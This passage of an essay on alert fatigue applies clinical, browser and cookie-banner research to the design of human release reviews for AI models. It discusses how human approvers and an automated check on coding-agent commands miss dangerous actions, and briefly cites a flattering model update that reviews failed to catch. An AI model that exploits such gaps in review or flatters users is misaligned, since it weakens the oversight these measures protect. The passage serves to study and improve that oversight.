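Many of these overrides were probably right, although the rates look like carelessness. In Alabama, 70% of the alerts concerned a drug the patient had already received, and only 9.7% concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record. At the other hospital, pharmacists who checked overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one alert in eleven justified medical action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the problem or the alert was irrelevant.

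Clinicians respond to a larger share of alerts when fewer are irrelevant. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers medical practices that had removed unimportant drug interaction alerts. Clinicians there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. Some of the others were serious mistakes that left patients at greater risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

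An override rate therefore depends on the quality of the warnings as well as the care of the reviewers. In the example with 40 tests, a perfect reviewer, who approved every fit candidate and declined every unfit one, would still override the warnings on 89% of the candidates that had any. A reviewer who ignored every warning would have a rate of 100%, so a manager who saw only the override rate would have trouble telling the two apart.

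Overrides are also a poor measure of fatigue, because a quick override can follow a sound judgement and someone exhausted by warnings can still respond to them slowly and carefully. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026). Some said they dismissed alerts automatically, and one compared it to playing "whack-a-mole". But the doctors also said that an alert they dismissed quickly could still be a useful reminder. Others found alerts tiring because they took them seriously and had to work out what they meant.

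To learn whether its reviewers are paying attention, a lab should record more than their overrides. The tool can log whether a reviewer opened the evidence behind a warning, and staff can later check whether the reasons for a sample of overrides were sound. However, a log of opened pages doesn't show that anyone read them, and checking overrides takes time that staff could spend reviewing new release candidates.

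### Volume, repetition and familiarity

Researchers have two main explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people get more warnings than they have time to sort through. The other is desensitisation, in which people gradually stop responding to a warning they have seen many times. Removing useless warnings should reduce overload, while changing a familiar warning's appearance might help with desensitisation.

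*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested whether clinicians accept fewer alerts when they receive more of them or see the same ones repeatedly. It used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, which included about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to give a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders they had already seen about the same patient that year.

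The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference. Clinicians also did not become less responsive to six newly introduced reminders over the months, which is evidence against desensitisation. However, Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

If each extra reminder really causes the 30% drop in acceptance, adding one can reduce the total number of reminders that clinicians act on. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on an average of 0.60 per visit. With four reminders, the acceptance rate falls to 14% and the average to 0.56. With six, the average is about 0.41.

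The study doesn't show that the drop is causal, because it compared different clinicians and did not assign reminders at random. Clinicians who received more reminders may have had patients who were harder to treat. Clinicians who received more drug alerts were also more likely to accept reminders, which conflicts with a simple account of overload. The 2006 review found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

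*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Browsers show a certificate warning when they can't confirm a website's identity, and harmless configuration mistakes by site owners cause many of these warnings. Chrome users went past 70% of certificate warnings but fewer than a quarter of warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, so people who ignored one kind of warning had not stopped responding to all of them.

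Firefox users bypassed only 33% of certificate warnings. By default, Firefox remembered which sites a user had accepted, so its users saw fewer repeated warnings. But its warning also took more clicks to bypass, and the two browsers may attract different people, so the comparison can't show how much the repeated warnings mattered.

In a later experiment, *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt and colleagues redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice more prominent. Nearly 30% more users chose it, but the researchers failed in their other aim of helping people understand the warning. A lab could get a similar result by making its warnings more forceful. Reviewers would stop more unfit candidates, but if they didn't understand the warnings, they would also stop more fit ones.

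The finding about repeated warnings is the most relevant to release reviews. A lab may review several versions of the same candidate in a month, and a known minor weakness can trigger the same warning each time. The tool can show the warning in full once, then list it as "unchanged since the last review" until the result gets worse. A "remind me later" button would add to the repetition by turning one warning into several. A new reviewer may never have seen the full warning, so the tool should show it in full to anyone who joins the review.

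### Severity levels and hard stops

If a tool displays all warnings the same way, a spelling mistake in the documentation can look as urgent as a failed test of whether the model helps with biological weapons. Grading warnings by severity should help reviewers find the most serious ones.

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to check prescriptions for drug interactions. Only one centre displayed alerts differently according to severity. Prescribers there accepted 29% of all alerts and 100% of the most severe ones, compared with 10% and 34% at the other centre.

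The 100% figure is weak evidence about attention because the first centre used a hard stop for its most severe alerts, which prevented the prescriber from going ahead with the order. The figures for moderately severe alerts, also 29% and 10%, are better evidence. But Paterno and colleagues did not assign the designs at random, so the centres may have differed in other ways, such as their staff or patients.

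The allergy alerts in Alabama listed the patient's past reaction, but prescribers overrode nearly all of them whatever the reaction was. This suggests that stating the severity inside a warning may not be enough. People who have stopped reading a type of warning won't notice a serious one unless it looks different from the rest.

A randomised trial shows that a hard stop, an alert that is almost impossible to override, can be both effective and dangerous. Brian Strom and colleagues tested one that warned against prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with a common antibiotic that can strengthen its effect and cause bleeding. They assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the hard stop or to usual practice. They counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop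 group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the usual-practice group.

The university's review board halted the trial after about six months because the hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately. According to Penn Medicine, none of them was harmed.

At the other group's rate, prescribers would have responded as desired in about 26 of the 194 hard-stop cases anyway. The hard stop therefore changed about 85 prescriptions, or roughly 21 for each delayed treatment. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how many of the 85 drug combinations would have harmed a patient, which the trial did not measure.

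*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, also mentions the four delays, but almost all the studies found that alerts improved prescribing. Most of those that measured patients' health found a benefit too. Alerts can be useful even when people override most of them, so a high override rate alone isn't a good reason for a lab to remove its warnings.

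Hard stops suit model launches better than they suit prescriptions, because a launch can usually wait. They should not apply to security fixes or to restoring an earlier version after a harmful release, because delaying these could be as dangerous as delaying treatment.

The lab also needs to be confident in any test that triggers a hard stop. If false warnings often block models that are fit to release, reviewers will soon ask for a way to override the block, and they may then use it when a model has a real fault.

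### Finding and removing faulty warnings

A few badly designed warnings can cause a large share of interruptions. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined the Mayo Clinic's hospital software, which had about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted staff. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides in the first six months of 2023. Staff overrode these eleven about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest.

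A panel of more than 30 specialists discussed why staff were ignoring the most common alerts. Some appeared at the wrong moment. Doctors often saw a reminder to check a patient's home medicines because they had opened the record before the pharmacist had finished that task. An alert about suicidal patients relied on old diagnoses such as depression, regardless of why the patient was currently in hospital, and gave nurses no way to act on it. Nurses overrode it 98% of the time. The hospital kept other alerts because of regulations.

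An alert can also become faulty when nobody has changed it. In April 2023, overrides of a hospital's alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply. The team used the logs to identify the alert, but technical staff found no error in its logic. The team had to interview the people who used it to find out what had gone wrong, and linked the rise to several causes, including the end of the hospital's rule that everyone wear a mask.

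Written comments can also reveal why people override warnings. Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center write about 86,000 comments a year when they respond to alerts, according to *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024). Some comments on a flu vaccine reminder said "out of season". In earlier research, comments that a patient was "already on insulin" led investigators to discover that an alert had missed some previous doses. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the comments on eight alerts, and specialists rated its summaries as more complete than doctors' summaries. A release-review team will usually have few enough comments to read them all.

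Removing alerts takes persistent work. Vanderbilt's "Clickbusters" programme put alerts through a ten-step review with the staff who received them and reduced unnecessary alerts by 15%. Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could remove 52% to 70% of its drug allergy alerts, because the patients had already received the drug and presumably tolerated it. They caution that prescribers may have been overriding alerts out of habit, so repeated prescriptions don't prove that each decision was sound.

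A warning may still be valid even if the last three AI models triggered it and nobody reported any harm. Users may not have recognised the harm, or the fault may matter only under conditions that haven't occurred yet. Before the *Challenger* accident, engineers had seen damaged seals on space shuttle flights that returned safely. A lab should therefore decide whether to remove a warning by checking what it measures, and treat a run of uneventful releases as weaker evidence.

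### Repeated approvals in Claude Code

People can also tire of permission requests, even those without warnings. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software with an AI agent, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks.

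Most commands are harmless, so approving 97% of them could be correct. To find out, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

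Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall in longer sessions.

This is the clearest evidence that people can approve dangerous actions by habit, but it has weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, part of the fall from 17% to 5% could come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

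Anthropic sees the contrast between prompts and plans as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, because a plan comes before the work starts and describes something the user cares about. But users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. The 39% figure shows that people are willing to disagree with the agent, but not that they can recognise danger.

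Frequent prompts also led people to switch off the protection. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission prompts. Release reviewers can do something similar, for example by filtering out all yellow warnings or asking an assistant to clear them. A tool with too many warnings can therefore give less protection than one with only a few.

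A release review most resembles these sessions when it has many small approvals. A lab might ask a reviewer to sign off on each of 40 test reports, then the documentation, then each stage of the rollout. By the last signature, the reviewer may be approving everything. A review that ends in one decision after a discussion is more like judging a plan.

### When faults are rare

Even with the least informative screen, volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues blocked a much larger share of dangerous actions than Anthropic's testers did. The two groups' tasks differed in many ways. For example, half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, while each tester saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

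People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in pictures of cluttered objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12%.

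Later work on visual search attributes most of the effect to a change in people's threshold for reporting a target, with little loss of skill. Some change of this kind is sensible, because a suspicious sign is more likely to be a false alarm when real faults are rare. In the signal detection model of a release reviewer, the threshold that minimises total harm is:

best threshold = d' ÷ 2 + ln(odds that a candidate is fit ÷ harm ratio) ÷ d'

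The harm ratio is the harm of releasing an unfit model divided by the harm of declining a fit one. For a reviewer with a d' of 1.5 and a harm ratio of one, the best threshold is 0.75 when half of the candidates are unfit. When one in ten is unfit, the best threshold rises to about 2.2, and a reviewer who uses it approves 76% of the unfit candidates. With a harm ratio of nine and the same share of unfit candidates, the best threshold returns to 0.75.

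Reviewers may adjust to how rarely they see a fault and forget how much harm one could do. A lab could counter this by occasionally showing reviewers past failures, or by planting test cases, which also serve as an audit. The size of the effect in release reviews is uncertain, because reading a report over several days is very different from searching a picture for a few seconds.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) suggests that more approvals don't always mean worse ones. The study followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, but the share that the company later reverted did not rise.

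This is evidence that more approvals don't always lead to carelessness. However, if the number of changes doubles and the same share is reverted, the number of reverted changes also doubles. Counting reversals also misses faults that nobody has noticed or that somebody repaired without undoing the change. The study is more relevant to small updates than to the release of a new frontier model, which a lab can't always undo as easily once people have used it.

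### Whether an automated check should take over

Anthropic published its figures to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with auto mode. It argued that an imperfect check applied consistently is safer than approval by a person who has stopped reading the prompts. In August the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its Claude Code plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

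In the permission-prompt experiment, the testers caught almost nothing that auto mode missed. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. If either could have stopped a command, they would together have blocked 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

But the experiment measured only how often each side blocked dangerous commands, so a useless check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account, also reports how often a check blocked actions it should have allowed. The check has two stages: a fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower one rechecks only the flagged actions. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, while the full check wrongly blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also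 raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, although this figure is rough because the company had only 52 real examples.

The two-stage check shows how to reduce false warnings. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1% of the actions flagged by the first stage would be dangerous, compared with about 17% of those blocked by the full check. A review tool could do the same by having a staff member or a model examine each failed test before it becomes a warning. The reviewer would then see far fewer false warnings, but the extra check would also remove some real ones.

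Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

The argument for an automated check is much weaker for the decision to release a model. Auto mode checks each command against rules about known dangers, such as deleting shared data or sending secrets outside the company. A release review has to deal with faults that nobody has thought to test for, such as the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Auto mode's mistakes are also usually less harmful. When it wrongly blocks a command, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, and when it wrongly allows one, the damage normally affects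 one user or organisation, whereas a mistaken release can affect everyone who uses the model.

Release decisions are also probably too rare to tire people the way permission prompts do. Anthropic limits its own claim, still recommending that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In an earlier account, it warned that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of critical infrastructure.

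The argument does apply to the routine work that comes before the decision. Software can check all 40 test reports for missing runs, wrong settings and results beyond the agreed limits, as thoroughly in the last report as in the first. The safest arrangement lets software block a candidate or refer it to a person, but never approve one. A person would then have fewer and more important questions to decide.

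### Which warnings should interrupt

A warning should interrupt the reviewer only if it could change the decision. If five interrupting tests each wrongly flag 2% of fit candidates, about 10% of those candidates would trigger an interruption, compared with 87% in the example with 40 tests. The other results can go in a list that reviewers read when they choose. A combined score would save more space but hide which test had failed. Reviewers may not look at the list, however. The junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed missed the quieter alerts most often. A short line next to the decision, such as "7 results outside the normal range, 2 of them new", would make the list harder to overlook.

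Severity levels need written definitions based on the harm a fault could do. The highest level could block a launch, the middle level could require a written answer, and the lowest could appear only in the list. Teams will tend to rate their own tests as severe, because nobody wants to be blamed for a missed warning. A fixed limit on the number of blocking tests would force the lab to choose between them, but it could also exclude a test that should block a launch. Someone senior should therefore be able to raise the limit, but should have to explain why.

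Each warning should have a named owner and expire on a set date unless the owner renews it. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended that their hospital assign owners to alerts, and the Mayo Clinic already asked people who proposed a new alert to report on its value within three months. Before renewing a warning, the owner of a release test should check how often the warning appeared, how often it changed a decision and what reviewers wrote when they overrode it.

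Removal dates can be dangerous for warnings about rare disasters. A test that checks whether models help with biological weapons may never flag a candidate, but that is no reason to drop it. The owner can confirm that the test still works by running it on models that should fail. If the owner has left or doesn't respond, a minor warning can disappear by default on its removal date, but a blocking one should stay until somebody decides to remove it.

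A warning is easier to act on if it comes with a next step. The flu vaccine reminder at Vanderbilt had a button for ordering the vaccine, while some other alerts only announced a problem. In a review tool, a warning about a failed test could include a button that puts the candidate on hold, fills in the name of the test as the reason and requires a satisfactory rerun before the candidate is reviewed again. Reviewers with a real concern would then be less likely to override the warning just to finish the form. The button might also lead them to hold more candidates that are fit for release because of false warnings, so it should appear only with warnings that have proved reliable.

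Several warnings about the same fault should appear as one. If a candidate model gives unsafe medical advice in five languages, the tool can show one warning covering all five results. The reviewer can then make one decision instead of dismissing five messages. Grouping depends on someone recognising that the results have the same cause, and a wrong grouping could hide a second fault.

Labs should also be careful about combining several model changes into one release to reduce the number of reviews. Changes that pass their own tests can still cause a fault together, as in OpenAI's flattering update, so someone has to review the combined candidate. But if the candidate fails, staff will find it harder to tell which change is responsible. They can attach the test results for each change to the final review, so the reviewer can consult them without having to approve each change separately.

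## How much work it takes to reject, and how many people must agree

Approving and rejecting a model often take the same number of clicks, but a rejection usually creates more work. An approval normally ends the reviewer's involvement, while after a rejection somebody has to explain the fault, tell the team that built the model, arrange a fix and perhaps defend the decision in a meeting.

A reviewer can avoid the extra work of rejecting a release by approving it, or by staying silent and hoping a colleague will object. The harm from silence depends on how many people must agree before the release goes ahead.

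### What each answer sets in motion

In SageMaker's current console, reviewers choose "approved" or "rejected" from the same dropdown menu. An older version also has a comment field, which is optional for either choice. Recording either decision therefore takes the same effort, but the consequences differ. AWS lists these consequences for projects built from SageMaker's templates, which are ready-made set-ups for training and deploying models.

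| Change of status | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Pending to approved | Starts deploying this version |
| Pending to rejected | "No action" |
| Rejected to approved | Starts deploying this version |
| Approved to rejected | Deploys the latest version that is still approved |

When a reviewer rejects a model, the template correctly doesn't deploy it, but it also doesn't create a task for the team, set a date for another review or name anyone to fix the fault. Unless the team adds these steps, the reviewer has to arrange them by hand. A rejected model can also go live later if somebody changes its status to approved, and AWS doesn't mention any need for new evidence first.

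On GitHub, approving and rejecting also take the same number of clicks. The reviewer opens the request, selects the environments, optionally adds a comment, and presses either "Approve and deploy" or "Reject". According to GitHub, a rejection makes the whole workflow fail. The team then sees a failed run, much as it would after a software crash, with no explanation unless the reviewer wrote one.

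A lab that wants to know how hard it is to reject a model should consider the number of clicks, the text each answer requires, the meetings and follow-up work, and whose name appears on the decision. One person who delays a model that is fit for release by rejecting it is easier to blame than any of six people who share responsibility for approving an unfit one.

Extra work raises the evidence threshold. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a candidate is unfit, H the harm of releasing an unfit model, D the harm of declining a fit one, and e the extra work of declining, all on one scale. Declining is the better choice for the reviewer if:

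p > (D + e) ÷ (H + D)

With H = 9, D = 1 and no extra work to decline, the reviewer declines when the chance of a fault is above 10%. If the extra work weighs as much as wrongly declining a fit model (e = 1), the threshold rises to 20%. But the reviewer does all the work, while most of the harm from a bad release falls on other people. A reviewer who feels only a third of each harm but all of the work would approve until the chance of a fault reached 40%.

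The simplest way to reduce the work of rejecting a candidate is to have the software handle the follow-up. When a reviewer rejects a candidate, the tool can open a task for the team, attach the failed results and include a field for what a new version would have to show. It can also block a change from "rejected" to "approved" until someone adds new evidence. Some candidates aren't worth fixing, so reviewers also need a way to close a case permanently, or the team will collect tasks that nobody intends to do.

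### Hiding the refusal button

The most direct experiments on making refusal harder concern cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask visitors to let a website track them. Many banners put the "accept all" button on the first page and the "reject all" button on a later one. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined 680 popular websites in Britain and found that only 12.6% had both buttons on the same page.

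The researchers then asked 40 people in the United States to install a browser extension that showed them eight banner designs as they browsed normally. Taking "reject all" off the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. In 93% of cases, people never went beyond the first page. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on internet privacy rules, reports that moving this button has an effect of 20 to 30 points, the largest of any change to a banner. Most changes to the wording made no significant difference.

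A larger experiment found a smaller rise in acceptance. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomly varied the banners that 563 Americans saw. Their software passed each person's choice on to the website when it could. People could also close the banner without answering. The table shows how people responded during a week of their own browsing.

| Response | Both buttons on the first page | Change when "reject all" moved | Change when "accept all" moved |
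|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 61% | +5 points | −43 points |
| Reject all | 14% | −9 points | +9 points |
| Close without answering | 22% | +2 points (could be chance) | +30 points |

Moving either button deterred about seven in ten of the people who would otherwise have used it. Many of them didn't switch to the opposite answer. When "accept all" was hard to reach, most of those who stopped accepting closed the banner instead. Nouwens and colleagues showed unanswered banners again, which may be one reason they found a larger rise in acceptance. Changing the colour or order of the buttons shifted acceptance by less than four percentage points.

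The effect of making an option harder to choose also depends on how many people want it. In the first experiment in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), most of the 228 participants agreed to tracking regardless of the banner's design, so making refusal harder could change few decisions. In the second experiment, with 255 participants, making agreement harder moved people towards refusal.

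A badly placed "reject" button could therefore do serious harm without changing a lab's approval rate much. If reviewers want to reject 10 of 100 candidates and the design leads them to approve seven of those instead, approvals rise only from 90 to 97, but those seven may include most of the unfit models. Other reviewers may leave the candidate pending, as people closed the banner, and the tool's time limit then determines what happens to it.

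### Whether professionals are put off too

One extra click would probably not stop a release reviewer from rejecting a model. Someone who has studied a model for a week won't mind opening a second page. Deciding is also the reviewer's job, and colleagues will ask about a missing decision. People who see a cookie banner, by contrast, are trying to reach a website and rarely notice any consequence of their answer.

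But rejecting a model can take hours of extra work instead of seconds, and evidence from the American patent system suggests that this much extra work can affect professionals' decisions. The legal scholars Frakes and Wasserman explain that the patent office presumes an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who wants to refuse it has to find grounds. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, and those who are short of time may search less thoroughly and grant patents that they should have refused.

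In one working paper, patent examiners granted more patents after promotions that reduced their time for each application. Promotion can also change other things, such as how closely a supervisor checks the work, so time pressure may not explain the whole increase. Still, examiners resemble release reviewers more than website visitors do, because examiners are trained, have a duty to decide and sign their decisions.

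On this evidence, a lab should put both buttons on the same screen, which is easy, but it will probably gain more by cutting the hours of work a reviewer has to do after a rejection. It can assign someone to write up the fault for the reviewer, or ask the launch team to prepare the case for the next review. Somebody still has to do the work, and a launch team may play down its own model's faults, so the reviewer should check what it writes.

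### Reasons for one answer or for both

Requiring a written reason makes an answer harder to give, but it can also make people think. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec tested this in *Think Before You Accept* (2026) with students on a data science course at an American university. Each student drafted a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers had designed four of them to be flawed. For example, one cited an invented theory, and another misread what a statistical result would mean.

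The main comparison involved 129 students. All accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and half also wrote a brief reason for every answer. The d' and c figures are rough estimates from each group's combined answers.

| | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject only | 65% | 81% | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Written reason for each answer | 41% | 86% | 1.31 | 0.43 |

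Students who gave reasons became much better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones. They also accepted sound suggestions slightly more often. That increase could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the extra work made students reject everything.

Requiring more clicks did not by itself stop students from accepting every suggestion. A third group of 62 students could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did so. Among students who had to judge each suggestion separately without giving a reason, 31% accepted all eight. The figure was 16% among those who wrote reasons, although that difference was only borderline statistically significant. A review tool that splits one approval into eight tick boxes may therefore give reviewers more work without making them think more carefully.

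Many of the reasons were shallow. Students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote comments such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", and some gave the same few words for every flawed suggestion. Of those who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned that it might be false. Others rejected it because it didn't support their argument, so they were right for a reason that could mislead them next time. Hospital doctors similarly left a preselected reason in place to get past an alert.

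Tao and colleagues can't tell whether writing the reasons helped or whether students just spent longer on the task. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than an AI model would normally produce, and the work was ungraded. Release reviewers have more at stake and already write reports, so requiring a reason may add less for them.

Requiring a reason for only one answer is instead meant to discourage that answer. Meeker and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, randomly assigned 47 American practices to different ways of reducing needless prescriptions. In some practices, doctors who ordered antibiotics for an illness the drugs don't help, such as a cold, had to write a justification for the patient's record. If they left it blank, "no justification given" appeared in the record. Doctors who cancelled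 the order didn't have to write anything.

Over 18 months, the prescribing rate for such illnesses fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in practices with this rule. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices without any of the measures, so the rule accounts for about seven percentage points of the drop. A smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found no significant effect of written justification for these illnesses. Overall prescribing in the pilot fell from 24.7% to 5.2% after all the clinicians had completed a training module, so the effect of any single measure would have been hard to detect.

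Discouraging prescriptions made sense in these trials because the antibiotics were the wrong treatment. A review tool that requires reasons only for rejection similarly pushes reviewers to approve, but nobody knows in advance whether approval is right. Requiring reasons only for approval favours rejection, which a lab might choose for its riskiest models. For most reviews, the tool should require a reason for either decision.

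Rejecting a release can take more work than approving it even when both forms have the same text box, because "all tests passed" is easier to write than an account of a fault. To even out the work, a lab can ask reviewers who approve to name the most worrying result and explain why it is acceptable, and ask reviewers who reject to name the result that decided the matter. These questions may also lead to fewer empty answers, but they take time, so the lab should keep them for major decisions rather than use them for every test report.

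### How many approvals to require

GitHub lets a team list up to six people or groups as reviewers for a deployment, and one approval is enough. Six names suggest careful checking, but the arithmetic can work the other way. Suppose that six reviewers judge independently and that each would approve an unfit candidate with probability 0.3. If those who object stay silent, the candidate is blocked only when all six object. The chance of release is:

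1 − 0.7⁶ = 0.88

The group releases 88% of unfit candidates, although each member alone would have stopped 70% of them.

Objectors on GitHub can press "Reject", which ends the run, so the first reviewer to approve or reject decides the outcome. If every objector did this and the reviewers answered in random order, 30% of unfit candidates would be released, the same as with a single reviewer. If half of the objectors stayed silent to avoid the work of rejecting, about 46% would be released, so a one-approval rule becomes more dangerous as rejecting gets harder.

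Suppose six reviewers decide independently, and each approves an unfit candidate with probability 0.3 and a fit one with probability 0.95. If release requires all six approvals, an unfit candidate has a 0.07% chance of release (0.3⁶) and a fit one has a 74% chance (0.95⁶). Requiring more than one approval but fewer than six often works better. In a group of 100 candidates of which 10 are unfit, raising the requirement from five approvals to six stops, on average, about 0.1 more unfit models and 21 more fit ones. The stricter rule is worthwhile only if releasing an unfit model does more than about 200 times as much harm as declining a fit one.

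These figures are too optimistic because real reviewers aren't independent. They usually read the same report, so they are all likely to miss a fault that it doesn't show. Suppose the report doesn't show the fault in a quarter of unfit candidates, and each reviewer then approves with probability 0.9. When the report shows the fault, each approves with probability 0.1. A single reviewer still approves 30% of unfit candidates overall, but the group's results are very different. We assume for the table that only approvals count and that an objector alone can't stop a release.

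| Approvals needed out of six | Fit candidates released | Unfit candidates released, independent reviewers | Unfit candidates released, shared report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Over 99.9% | 88% | 60% |
| Two | Over 99.9% | 58% | 34% |
| Four | 99.8% | 7.0% | 25% |
| Five | 97% | 1.1% | 22% |
| Six | 74% | 0.07% | 13% |

When reviewers all read the same report, requiring unanimity lets through about 180 times as many unfit models as it would if their judgments were independent. Adding a seventh reviewer who reads that report lowers the share of unfit models approved only from 13% to 12%. If the seventh reviewer instead runs separate tests and approves 30% of unfit models regardless of what the report says, the share falls to 4%. Reviewers can share a gap in their evidence when none of the available tests measures a fault, as happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update.

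A lab should give some reviewers different evidence before requiring more people to sign off. One reviewer could talk to the model without seeing its test scores, and another could look for faults in areas the standard tests don't cover. This takes more work than sending everyone the same document, and reviewers may find it harder to compare their conclusions.

### Votes that other reviewers can see

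Reviewers can also lose their independence by seeing each other's votes, an effect economists call herding. If a third reviewer has doubts but can see that the first two approved, they may assume the others know something they don't and approve as well.

The FDA changed how its advisory committees vote in 2007, partly to prevent this. The committees consist of outside experts who advise the agency on difficult decisions about drugs and medical devices. Members used to vote and explain themselves one after another. They now vote at the same time and give their reasons afterwards.

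In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou examined the change using transcripts of 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016. Unanimous votes fell from 45% of all votes to 26%. Under the old procedure, 6 of the 70 drugs (8.6%) that a committee recommended and the FDA approved later left the market for reasons of safety or effectiveness, compared with 5 of 145 (3.4%) under the new one. The committees didn't become stricter, as they recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

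This pattern suggests better judgement, but 11 withdrawals are too few to be sure, and the older drugs had more time for problems to appear. An analysis that adjusted for this difference in time found no significant effect on withdrawals, but it found a significant fall in new boxed warnings among drugs that started without one. The voting procedure may not account for all of the improvement, because the agency also tightened its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period and the study had no comparison group.

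Researchers disagree about why the votes changed. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, fitted a model to the committees' votes and estimated that about half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. On average, 9% of the votes cast in sequence were herd votes. Temporary members were more likely than regular members to follow others.

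Chan and Markou attribute most of the change to the discussion before the vote. Members who could no longer see how others voted before casting their own votes had more reason to question them first, and after 2007 they asked each other more questions, shared the speaking time more equally and covered more topics. Once the researchers accounted for the range of topics, the voting procedure itself no longer had a detectable effect on unanimity. If Chan and Markou are right, a review tool that only hides the votes will miss much of the benefit, because reviewers also need to share what they know in discussion.

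Experiments on scientific peer review have had mixed results. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) found no sign that reviewers followed whoever opened the discussion. Their scores did move towards the group's initial average, but according to the paper, more agreement doesn't always mean more accuracy. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Shah, 2024), conducted at a 2022 AI conference, found that decisions were closer to senior reviewers' scores when participants could see each other's names. This may simply be because senior reviewers were right more often.

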